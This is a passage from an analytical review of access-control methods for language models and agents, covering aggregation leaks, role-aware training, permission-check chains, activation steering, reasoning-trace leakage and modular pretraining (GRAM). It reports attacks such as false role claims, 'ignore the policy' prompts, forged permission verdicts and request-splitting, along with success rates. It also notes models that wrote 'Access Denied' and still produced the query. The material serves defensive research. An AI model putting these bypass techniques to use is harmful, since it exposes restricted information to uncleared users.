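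Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats this as part of a larger problem. When several agents share a task, one may retrieve documents, another combine them and a third write the answer. "Authorization propagation" means keeping permissions correct along this whole chain. Tallam, who works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, divides the problem into three questions: how much authority one agent passes to another, whether permissions are still valid by the time the work is finished, and whether a user who may read each source separately may also see a result that combines them.

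This is the old inference problem, but agents make it harder. The function f is now a neural network whose behaviour nobody has specified, and the agent may choose its sources while it works, so the firm can't review the combination beforehand. Tallam doesn't claim a general solution. A firm can record which sources contributed to each answer and forbid particular combinations. For example, it could stop any level-0 task from using both the bankers' calendar and the lawyers' travel bookings. The rule, like a guard that logs its earlier answers, would have to apply across conversations, and it wouldn't block any other pair of clues that points to the deal.

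As evidence that the danger is practical, Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are individually harmless but together break a security policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. Only one of its four techniques involves combining clues about identity, so that figure doesn't measure how often aggregation alone succeeds. Tallam also cites a study closer to the company-Y case, in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people through a series of searches that were each permitted.

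Tallam gives the example of an analyst who asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, when the agents can't open a restricted memo about one of them. Tallam argues that the agents may give the analyst a partial summary but mustn't present it as complete. This helps the analyst, but if the warning appears only when there is a restricted memo, it reveals that the memo exists. An agent that has to hide the memo's existence must attach the same warning to every summary.

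The surveys of 2026 also leave the problem of aggregation unsolved. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named two main gaps: enforcing permissions while an agent runs, and limiting what it may combine. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add problems of timing in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, such as a stored result remaining available after the agent has lost access to its source. They also want benchmarks to examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. For company Y, such a benchmark would need to test whether any series of permitted questions could lead the employee to d.

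### Can a firm govern actions alone?

A firm might therefore give up on controlling the agent's reasoning and control only its actions. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes such a system. The agent can propose any action, but a tool runs only if it receives a signed permit for that exact action. A control program first puts the proposal into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or the order of fields don't matter. It then decides whether to issue a permit based on the action, the current policy and the state of the system. If anything fails, it issues no permit. In tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly got past the control.

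Fatmi deliberately excludes the agent's intentions, the meaning of what it writes and its reasoning. The control must always give the same decision for the same action so that an auditor can replay it, and judgements about meaning would undermine this. Fatmi also argues that reasoning matters less than action, since people can ignore or correct a bad conclusion, whereas a payment or a deleted database has immediate consequences.

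The argument is convincing for payments, but a secret is different because the information itself does the damage, and an employee who has read "we are buying Y" can't unread it. Fatmi's control would allow an email containing that sentence if the recipient and the tool were both permitted. To stop the email, a policy would have to recognise what the sentence means, however the agent words it, and Fatmi excludes that kind of judgement.

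Tallam objects more generally that checks at each boundary are necessary but not sufficient, because whether an answer is permitted depends on everything that went into it. FIDES also shows that a firm can control the data the planner's model reasons from, as well as the agent's actions. It uses fixed rules to decide which data reach the model. But if a and b are among the permitted data, these rules don't stop the model from inferring d.

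## Can a model be trained or steered to reason only with what its user is cleared for?

Other methods put the access rule inside the language model instead of controlling which data reach it. A single model holds all the firm's information, and the prompt states who is asking. Developers train the model, or alter its internal numbers while it runs, so that its answer depends on the user's role. If this worked completely, the firm would not need a separate agent for each clearance level.

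Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, write the goal as a formula. Let x be an instruction, r the user's role, y the answer and A(r) the set of instructions open to that role. Then

P(y | x, r) = the model's usual probability of y, if x ∈ A(r),

and if x is not in A(r), all the probability goes to a refusal.

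This condition restricts only the answer. A model can work out "we are buying Y" (d) in full and still satisfy the formula by refusing to state it. A model also satisfies the formula if it states d when an employee asks what the bankers and lawyers did this week, provided the firm has opened that question to all staff.

### Training on who may ask what

Almheiri and colleagues invented two organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises everyone directly, and in the other, the chief executive does so through four managers. They divided Dolly, an existing collection of instructions, among the roles by topic, and generated a second set with GPT-4.1 mini. They turned each instruction into four training examples by pairing it with the lowest role allowed to give it, that role's superior, a role not allowed to give it, and a role that doesn't exist in the organisation.

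They trained three kinds of system on 6,000 such examples per dataset. Small classifiers only decided whether to grant a request. Language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made the same decision by answering true or false. The same language models, trained differently, wrote either a full answer or a refusal.

A small classifier had the best accuracy on Dolly, 90.0%, but granted 18.9% of the forbidden requests. Llama 3.1 8B, answering true or false, had the best accuracy on the generated data, 89.3%, but granted 25.2% of the forbidden requests. The accuracy figures therefore overstate how well the systems performed. Models that wrote the answers themselves did worse, and each granted at least 24% of the forbidden requests on Dolly and at least 30% on the generated data.

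Nearly all the systems rejected people whose role didn't exist. A real colleague with the wrong role, as in the company-Y case, is harder to catch. On the generated data, Llama 3.1 8B turned away 74.8% of these requests. It turned away only 31.5% when the role was garbled, for example "one.two" instead of "1.2". Ordinary access-control software would reject all the garbled roles, because it refuses any role that isn't in its table.

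Training a model on known tricks helps somewhat. When users falsely claimed to be the chief executive or told the model to ignore the policy, a smaller Llama model resisted 70% of the time, and 87% after training on similar attempts. But the permissions are then part of the training, so a firm that moved a subject from level 1 to level 2 might have to train the model again. Almheiri and colleagues did not study how to change permissions after training.

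### A separate check

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested models on database questions. A user asks a question in English, and the model either refuses or writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. A program can work out exactly which response is right. The paper used 233 databases from two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles with access to different tables and columns.

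The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model received the question and the policy and did everything in a single step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. For the third, they fine-tuned models (trained them further) on Spider questions paired with the correct decisions.

Recall is the share of forbidden questions that the system refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. The F1 score combines them:

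F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Design | Spider recall | Spider F1 | BIRD recall | BIRD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 0.797 | 76.2% | 0.701 |
| Two steps, GPT-4o-mini for both | 86.2% | 0.877 | 94.7% | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 92.9% | 0.933 | 80.7% | 0.663 |

The separate check probably helps because a finished query names the tables and columns it uses, whereas a question in English does not. Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, the source of the training data, and much less well on BIRD.

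All three designs performed worse with longer policies. As policy length rose from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for the two-step design and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of forbidden queries let through rose from 5.5% to 33% in the two-step design. That is hard to reconcile with the 97.4% recall they report for the same test, which would mean that fewer than 3% got through. The fine-tuned model did badly on both measures.

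Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway. A firm that counted refusals by searching for that phrase would have recorded these responses as successes.

The program that supplied the correct decisions only compares the tables and columns a question needs with those the role may see. A database can make the same comparison before it returns any data, so a model's judgement adds little security here. That judgement would matter more where nobody can write such a program, for example in deciding whether a paragraph about travel plans gives away d. Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive systems need external checks as well as permission-aware models.

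### Writing out the permission check

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write the check down before it answers. The user's permission labels go into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that the operator writes, and documents and tools carry labels too. The model first writes which labels the request requires, then which labels the user has, and then a decision. Only after that does it write an answer or a refusal. If X is the whole prompt, T the written check and Y the answer, then

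P(Y, T | X) = P(T | X) · P(Y | X, T).

The last term shows that the answer depends on the check, which is the method's appeal. The method is limited because the answer still depends on X, which may contain the board memo (m).

Li and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on requests from users with the right labels, the wrong labels, or only a public label. They used five datasets. The subject served as the label in WMDP, which contains questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and in MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. The document's title served as the label in SQuAD and COVID-QA, which contain questions about documents. The fifth dataset, Mobile-Actions, tests the use of phone tools.

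On most of these tests, accuracy for cleared users was only slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B, it dropped from 68.2% to 67.8% on WMDP and from 89.5% to 86.1% on SQuAD. The drop on MMLU was larger, from 69.5% to 62.9%. Uncleared users got a refusal almost every time.

The method also held up against eight kinds of attack on the WMDP questions. Users with the wrong labels succeeded on at most two of the 732 questions (0.27%). But for users with only a public label, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, let through 6.5% of requests without any attack and up to 9.1% with one, while the other two models stayed below 0.3%.

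The written check controls whether the model answers, at least in Qwen3-1.7B, the model Li and colleagues used. To test whether the model was deciding on other grounds, they took cases in which the user was cleared and inserted a false judgement, such as "mismatch", at different stages of the check. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%.

This experiment only pushes the model towards refusing, whereas an attacker would want to forge a "match" for someone without clearance. The knowledge is still in the weights or the prompt, so a forged "match" might well release it. Tying the answer more closely to the decision makes the check more effective, but also makes a forged "match" more useful to an attacker.

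Models that have a thinking mode but no special training also make mistakes when they reason about permissions. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented personal records and a rule that only the person concerned or a registered representative could see each record. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 8B gave the data to 73% of users who weren't registered. With written reasoning, it gave the data to 96% of registered representatives and 28% of unregistered users, which is a large improvement but still too many leaks for reliable access control.

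Li and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers that pass between its layers, in two dimensions. At the end of the prompt, the points for cleared and uncleared users overlapped, even in the trained model. Just before the answer, they formed separate clusters. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the check moves requests into different regions of the model's internal space.

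By that point, however, the model has just written "match" or "mismatch", so its hidden states would probably differ anyway. The overlap at the end of the prompt may be more informative, because it suggests that the model has not yet separated forbidden questions from permitted ones. The map does not rule out that the model already represents the forbidden answer at that stage.

In the company-Y case, the check might fail without any visible error. The bankers' meeting (a) and the lawyers' flight (b) are both level 0, so the model can correctly write that the request needs level 0 clearance and that the user has it, and then conclude d.

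### Permissions as places in activation space

Other researchers change a model's activations directly, without changing its weights. Activations are the numbers a model uses to represent text. At each layer, each piece of text has a list of several thousand of them, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If two prompts differ only in the user's stated role, the distance and direction between their points show how the role changes the activations.

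Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that these points form a cluster for each role, most clearly in the middle layers. They average the points in each cluster to get an "anchor" c for that role. When a user with permission p asks something, the software measures how far the current point h lies from the user's own anchor. If h is close, the model answers normally, and if it is very far away, the model refuses. In between, the software shifts the point:

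h′ = h + α(cₚ − h) − β Σⱼ (cⱼ − h).

The first adjustment pulls h towards the user's anchor, and the second pushes it away from the anchor of every permission j the user lacks. In one dimension, suppose h is at 5, the user's anchor is at 0 and a single forbidden anchor is at 10. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, the pull is −3 and the push is −0.1, so h moves to 1.9 and the model continues from there.

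Their test set has 11,000 invented queries about five departments of a company. They ran it on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B-it. Attacks in which users pretended to have another role succeeded about 90% of the time with no rules, 28–31% with rules in the prompt, and 8–10% with steering.

The results without attacks are less impressive. Zhang and colleagues measured violations by counting restricted terms in the output, and the violation rate fell to between 0.5% and 0.9%. But the rate was only 2.5–4.7% with no permission rules, which left little room for improvement. The strength of the steering also barely affected it. Switching off the chosen pull left the rate at 1.3%, and switching off the chosen push left it at 2.0%.

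Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *PERMIT*. They give a model the same question and documents with and without a stated permission, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The differences lie mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions account for 80% of the variation, although reaching 95% takes 162.

PERMIT learns a set of such directions, which form the rows of a matrix R, and a small correction for each permission. It first reads off the position along those directions, z = Rh, and then changes only that part of the activations:

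h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z).

W and b are the learned correction for the user's permission, Rᵀ converts the change back into the model's full set of coordinates, and α sets the strength of that change. This is the "offset" version. A "gated" version instead multiplies each coordinate of z by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens some directions.

Sun and colleagues tested both on MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 documents from a healthcare system. There were four professional roles, each with four permission levels that determined which fields of a document the user could see. The table gives the share of answers that revealed something above the user's level:

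| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 17.7% |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| PERMIT, offset | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The offset version's answers were also about as accurate as those produced with rules in the prompt on Llama, and much more accurate on Qwen. When users falsely claimed administrator rights, it leaked in 1.0% of cases on Llama, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. Above a steering strength of about 0.5, however, answers began to lose permitted information too.

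These results are strong, but PERMIT steers only the effect of a stated permission. Its directions come from the difference between a prompt that says the user may see little and a prompt that says nothing about permissions. Moving along them makes the output resemble an answer to someone with fewer rights, but it does not find m in the model and remove it. Information from m can remain in the thousands of other dimensions, in the layers before the change, and in the prompt. The leakage rates measure only output, so tests for hidden knowledge would be needed to show whether the information remains.

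Zhang and colleagues argue that such separation is nearly impossible, because restricted knowledge is entangled with general abilities across the whole network. If so, attempts to confine restricted knowledge to removable modules face the same problem. They acknowledge that their own method may work less well when an answer combines information from several departments, and they test it only on single questions. Both limits matter in the company-Y case, where calendars from two departments together reveal the deal and an employee can ask as many questions as they like.

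### Private data in the reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. This text partly shows what a model does with data it was told to keep private.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles and asked them whether it was appropriate to share a detail, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders instead of real data in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts contained real data from the profile. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in 5.4% of its texts, while the others did so in about 1% or less.

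Green and colleagues made three models reason six times as long. This raised the share of answers that kept private data out by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of reasoning texts that used private data by about 12.

Newer models show the same pattern. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, all four model families with a thinking mode sometimes put protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer. This happened in 3–49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely revealed a record in its answers, but 50% of its replies exposed one in either the reasoning or the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

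Refusals also leaked information. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who didn't. Refusals that depend on the secret in this way fail the noninterference test.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) comes closest to the company-Y problem, because it concerns sensitive conclusions that an agent pieces together from separate fragments. Four models worked through the same 1,000 cases with reasoning off and then on. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of final answers that leaked such a conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4%. In some cases the model derived the conclusion in its reasoning text but left it out of the answer.

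The models in these three studies had neither Chain-of-Authorization's training nor PERMIT's steering, so their leakage rates can't be assumed to apply to those methods. The studies do show that an answer that leaks no data is poor evidence of how the model reached it. A model may also use data without writing it down, so the rates probably understate how often models use the data.

### What error rate is low enough?

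The researchers have good practical reasons to put permissions inside the model. A firm with many roles can't easily maintain a separate model for each, and Li and colleagues' tests used 1,234 permission labels for COVID-QA alone. Sun and colleagues point out that ordinary access control decides whether a model may have a document but not how the model uses it. That matters when a clerk may see the billing details in a medical record but not the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues want users to get the permitted part of an answer instead of a flat refusal.

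For such uses, a small error rate may be acceptable, especially if the firm keeps logs and one mistaken answer does limited harm. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement.

A secret like d is different because a single disclosure is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

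1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 1.4% | 13% | 75% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The lowest rate corresponds to one failure in Li and colleagues' 732 WMDP questions, the middle one to PERMIT on Llama under attack, and the highest to the anchor method under attack. Real attempts aren't independent, since an employee who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it. Even zero failures in 732 tests is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%.

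In a classified setting, the Bell-LaPadula rule against reading up allows no exceptions, but none of these methods guarantees compliance on every input.

They also address only disclosure. A model that finds m in the prompt has already read it before withholding it, and may also have derived d before withholding that. A check that refuses a request before any tool fetches m is a partial exception, because it prevents access provided that m isn't in the weights, but ordinary access control does this with fewer errors.

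The firm could still use such training as well as separate agents, since labels do not stop a level-0 agent from inferring d. Training that agent never to speculate about acquisitions, whether or not one is under way, would make it less likely to tell the employee d. Its refusals would also reveal nothing about m, because they would not depend on it.

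## Can restricted knowledge be confined to parts of a model that can be switched off?

Training a model to refuse, or steering it towards refusing, leaves the restricted information inside it. Some researchers instead try to store restricted knowledge in separate weights, which an operator can remove for users without clearance. If this works, the model serving those users does not contain the restricted knowledge.

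### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Department of Defense was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's summary of that report, says that models on the department's classified networks could then read secret documents but not learn from them. Training would take place in data centres accredited for such work. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department intended to test this first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

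Training a model on classified data could improve its answers. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* gives the example of situations that resemble past events the public never heard about.

A model that serves people with different clearances could reveal secrets to those not cleared to see them. For *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most closely guarded secrets*, German (2026) interviewed Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems. Raymond says compartments stop working if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. An analyst who covers Iraq could then ask for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia.

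Fine-tuning a model on classified libraries stores some of their content in its weights. This raises the model's own classification, so fewer people may use it. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes how to do this fine-tuning and calls the stage "getting a clearance", which is backwards in access-control terms.

The plan's progress since March is unclear. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies to run their models on its classified networks. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" models. Neither development shows that a model has trained on classified information, because a company can run a publicly trained model on a classified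 network or tune one on unclassified military text.

Several companies that work for the US government avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the weights. In the systems that German describes, the model looks up documents in a library that contains only what the analyst may see, and the software often deletes the questions and answers when the session ends. Each user again has a separate agent at that user's clearance level. The approach works well for facts that someone can look up, but less well for knowledge spread across thousands of reports, such as how a particular navy usually behaves, because no single document contains it.

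### One model for each level

The standard method, data filtering, is to train a separate model for each level and leave out all data above that level. The firm that is buying company Y would train its level-0 model on level-0 documents, its managers' model on levels 0 and 1, and the deal team's model on everything. The level-0 model's training data would not include the board memo (m). If the firm replaced m with a different memo and repeated the training, it would get the same level-0 model, so no question or trick could extract m from the weights.

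This guarantee is only as strong as the labels on the training data, and it is expensive because each additional label requires another full training run. The military lattice that Sandhu cites has 21 labels in use, so it would require 21 models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost prohibitive for the largest models.

### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that is meant to give the effect of several filtered models from one training run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a technology company that collaborated with Anthropic on the project. They want to prevent misuse rather than protect secrets. Knowledge of virology helps people make both vaccines and weapons, so a developer might want to offer it only to a vetted laboratory.

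Each of a language model's many layers contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a group of artificial neurons that processes each word separately. GRAM adds small groups of neurons next to each MLP, one for each restricted subject. For example, the virology neurons in all the layers form the virology module. Everything else, including the attention blocks and the original MLPs, is the core.

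The output of the expanded MLP is a sum:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the core's MLP, which is always on. E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each module's m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off.

During training, a model predicts the next word, and the software calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. These calculated changes are the gradients. Ordinarily every weight changes after every batch of text. GRAM uses the label on the text to decide which weights take part:

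| Text | Parts that predict | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that is on |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core sometimes |
| No label | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |

The random module in the first row gets the core used to working with different modules switched on. To serve a user who isn't cleared for virology, the operator deletes the virology module or sets its m to 0.

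The firm can't separately label knowledge in an ordinary model's weights, but it can label a module. It could classify a module at level 2, for example, and a session's level would then be the join of the levels of the modules it loads.

Anthropic describes a simple version in which only the virology module learns from virology text, but the core also learned from 30% of the restricted batches in one experiment and 50% in another. In a test with children's stories, when the core learned from none of the restricted text, the model did slightly worse on general text and on the restricted topics it was supposed to keep. When the core learned from all of it, removing a module achieved little because fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance. The experiments therefore compromise by letting the core learn from some restricted text, which is reasonable for virology but harder to accept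 for a secret.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance by comparing each model with a baseline that trained on all the data. Let ℓ(M, D) be the error that model M makes in predicting text D, and let L be the curve that shows how the baseline's error on D fell during training. Read backwards, L⁻¹ gives the training step at which the baseline reached a particular error. With B for the finished baseline, the compute ratio is

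CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D)).

A ratio of 1 means that M predicts D as well as the finished baseline, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it does as well as the baseline did halfway through its training. An ideal model would score at least 1 on all data its user is allowed to access and 0 on all other data.

No method gets near 0, because much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is general English. A filtered model is the useful comparison because it shows how well a model predicts text on a subject missing from its training data.

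### Forty-eight story topics

The smallest experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories about a deadline, got a module each, and the other 44 formed the general data. The models had 26 million parameters. Besides GRAM and filtering, Roland and colleagues tested four other methods:

- LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each topic on top of a model that has seen only general data.
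- Full fine-tuning, which trains a complete copy of such a model for each topic.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method. It takes a finished model and trains it to spread its predictions evenly over all words when it meets an unwanted topic.
- DEMix, an earlier design with a separate module for each subject and no shared MLP.

To test whether a topic was really gone, they then fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios:

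| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matches filtering in every column. Fine-tuning also raises both models' scores by the same amount, which suggests that the GRAM model was learning the topic from scratch, as a filtered model must. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics overstate how well it removed them, because its general performance was lower too. DEMix barely learned anything, because each of its modules had to learn basic English from a small share of the stories.

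After unlearning with MaxEnt, the model seemed to have lost part of the topic, but a little fine-tuning took it to 0.98, almost level with a model that had never unlearned anything. The training had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Roland and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a few examples were enough to reverse other unlearning methods. An ordinary employee can't fine-tune the firm's model, but knowledge that remains in the weights might also come out in response to a cleverly worded question.

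Sample stories illustrate the effect of removal. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, the GRAM model writes that he meets a small alien with big round eyes. With the module off, he sees tiny silver robots with big bright eyes. The story remains fluent, but the model replaces the alien with the closest concept still available.

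### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next experiment used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The general data came to 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private software. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

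GRAM and LoRA both came close to the results of filtering on general text, on the domains that were kept and on the domains that were removed. Training each took as much computing power as training a single ordinary model, whereas filtering took five times as much to produce five versions. A GRAM module or a LoRA adapter adds at most 10% to the active MLP parameters.

For the recovery test, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens from each removed domain, about 1.3% of the data used to train that domain's module. GRAM and LoRA resisted relearning about as well as filtering, and MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The test represents an attacker with limited resources; with much more data, even a filtered model would partly learn the domain.

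The experiments with the stories and with the 800-million-parameter models both show that GRAM can imitate filtering. But they measure only how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer a question about viruses or write an exploit.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. They tested a version that kept virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, their compute ratios on the removed domains fell, and fine-tuning recovered less.

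Each model size above 800 million parameters had only one run. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined updates from different batches. In a check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed domains at about 0.7. This check was also a single run, so its exact values deserve little weight.

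In the post that accompanies the paper, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the domains removed from them. The compute ratio falls because the baseline improves faster. A small baseline gets most of its skill on virology papers from general English, which the core also learns. A large baseline learns more virology itself, and the core can't match that. The ratio therefore shows that removal takes away a growing share of the full model's ability, but not that the reduced model becomes less capable, which is what matters to an attacker.

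The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model. Nobody on the project has yet worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, that is, train it to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. Instruction tuning could strengthen the separation or undo it. If the firm trained its assistant to answer questions with the level-2 module on, using example answers that drew on m, the core would learn from those answers unless someone routed them like any other level-2 text.

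### Several modules on together

With four modules, an operator can choose among 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model. In this experiment, GRAM never had more than one module on during training, but it predicted virology text as well with all four on as with only the virology module on. Adding all four LoRA adapters together lowered performance in every domain. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

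They also increased the number of modules in the children's stories experiment from 4 to 20. Twenty modules would be enough for a lattice with 21 labels in use if the core served the lowest label. General performance stayed at about 0.88, and performance on kept topics at about 0.9. Performance on removed topics was 0.65–0.74, or 0.71–0.84 after fine-tuning, and rose modestly as the number of modules grew. This is encouraging for an institution with many compartments, although the topics of children's stories are probably easier to tell apart than an agency's files.

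### Missing labels

All these methods need labels on the training data. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half of them and trained models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learned restricted subjects from it. Both methods scored 0.85 on the removed domains, while GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

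Their explanation, which they have not tested directly, is an effect called absorption. Once the virology module has become good at virology by training on labelled examples, later virology texts tend to change it more than they change the core, even when those texts are unlabelled.

The comparison is fair for a developer who scrapes text from the web, but less fair for an institution with secrets. A careful security officer would treat an unlabelled document as restricted, so filtering would lose much useful general text but would not leak. Missing labels are also a milder problem than wrong ones. GRAM switches on all its modules for text known to be unlabelled, but if someone marks m as level 0, GRAM trains the core on it like any other level-0 text. Such mistakes also tend to come in groups, because a team that forgets to mark its first memo about a deal may well forget to mark the second.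 Roland and colleagues list non-random errors among their open questions.

### Where the idea came from

Gururangan and colleagues proposed DEMix in 2022. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, a way to choose which weights learn from which data. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced selective gradient masking, which confined restricted knowledge to a removable part of the weights. GRAM combines modules for each subject with gradient routing and adds a large core that is always on.

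Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan developed NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), a method similar to GRAM, at the same time. According to Roland and colleagues, NULLs assigns sparse sets of weights to many individual facts and was tested at one model size, while GRAM isolates a few broad subjects and was tested at many sizes. The firm wants to hide something closer to a single fact than to a broad subject. But NULLs lets restricted text update the shared weights, whereas GRAM prevents this at least part of the time.

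### An adapter for each level

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a trained model's weights alone and adds a small correction. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The width of B is the rank r of the correction. In the models with 800 million parameters, W had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10 million, and r was about 128. B and A together then have 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) entries, about a tenth as many.

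AdapterSwap and PermissionedLLMs, two earlier proposals for access control, build on adapters of this kind. Each adapter holds what the model learned from one group of documents, and a user's session loads only the adapters the user is cleared for.

For the company-Y firm, this is probably a better choice than GRAM. GRAM's main advantage is that it produces the core and the modules in one training run, which matters when restricted knowledge is mixed into public text, as virology is. The firm's memos are not on the web, so a model that an outside developer trained on public text is already a filtered level-0 model with respect to m, and the firm doesn't have to pay to train it. The same applies to most military secrets, unless they have leaked.

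Adapters also give a stricter guarantee. The base model is finished before anyone trains an adapter on m, so m cannot have influenced it. With GRAM, m can influence the core in two ways. The core learns directly from some restricted batches, and it learns from general text while a random module is on, so its updates depend partly on what that module has learned. The firm could prevent both. But on the children's stories, after training without random modules, general performance was only 0.87 with a module on, compared with 0.98 with all modules off.

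A LoRA adapter is small, so it may not have room for a large body of knowledge. Roland and colleagues point out that their test favoured LoRA because it used little restricted text and trained on it only once. Adapters also work poorly when combined. On a ladder, the firm can avoid this by training one adapter on level 1 and another on levels 1 and 2 together, so that no user needs two at once. With compartments, it would need an adapter for every combination of labels that some user holds.

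### Limiting how much the model can compute

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) starts from least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. It defines a model's privilege as the set of internal computations the model can reach. Lowering this privilege makes the model less capable for one request and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

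Their method rewrites each chosen weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column of B and a row of A. At privilege g, the model uses only the first g pieces:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g.

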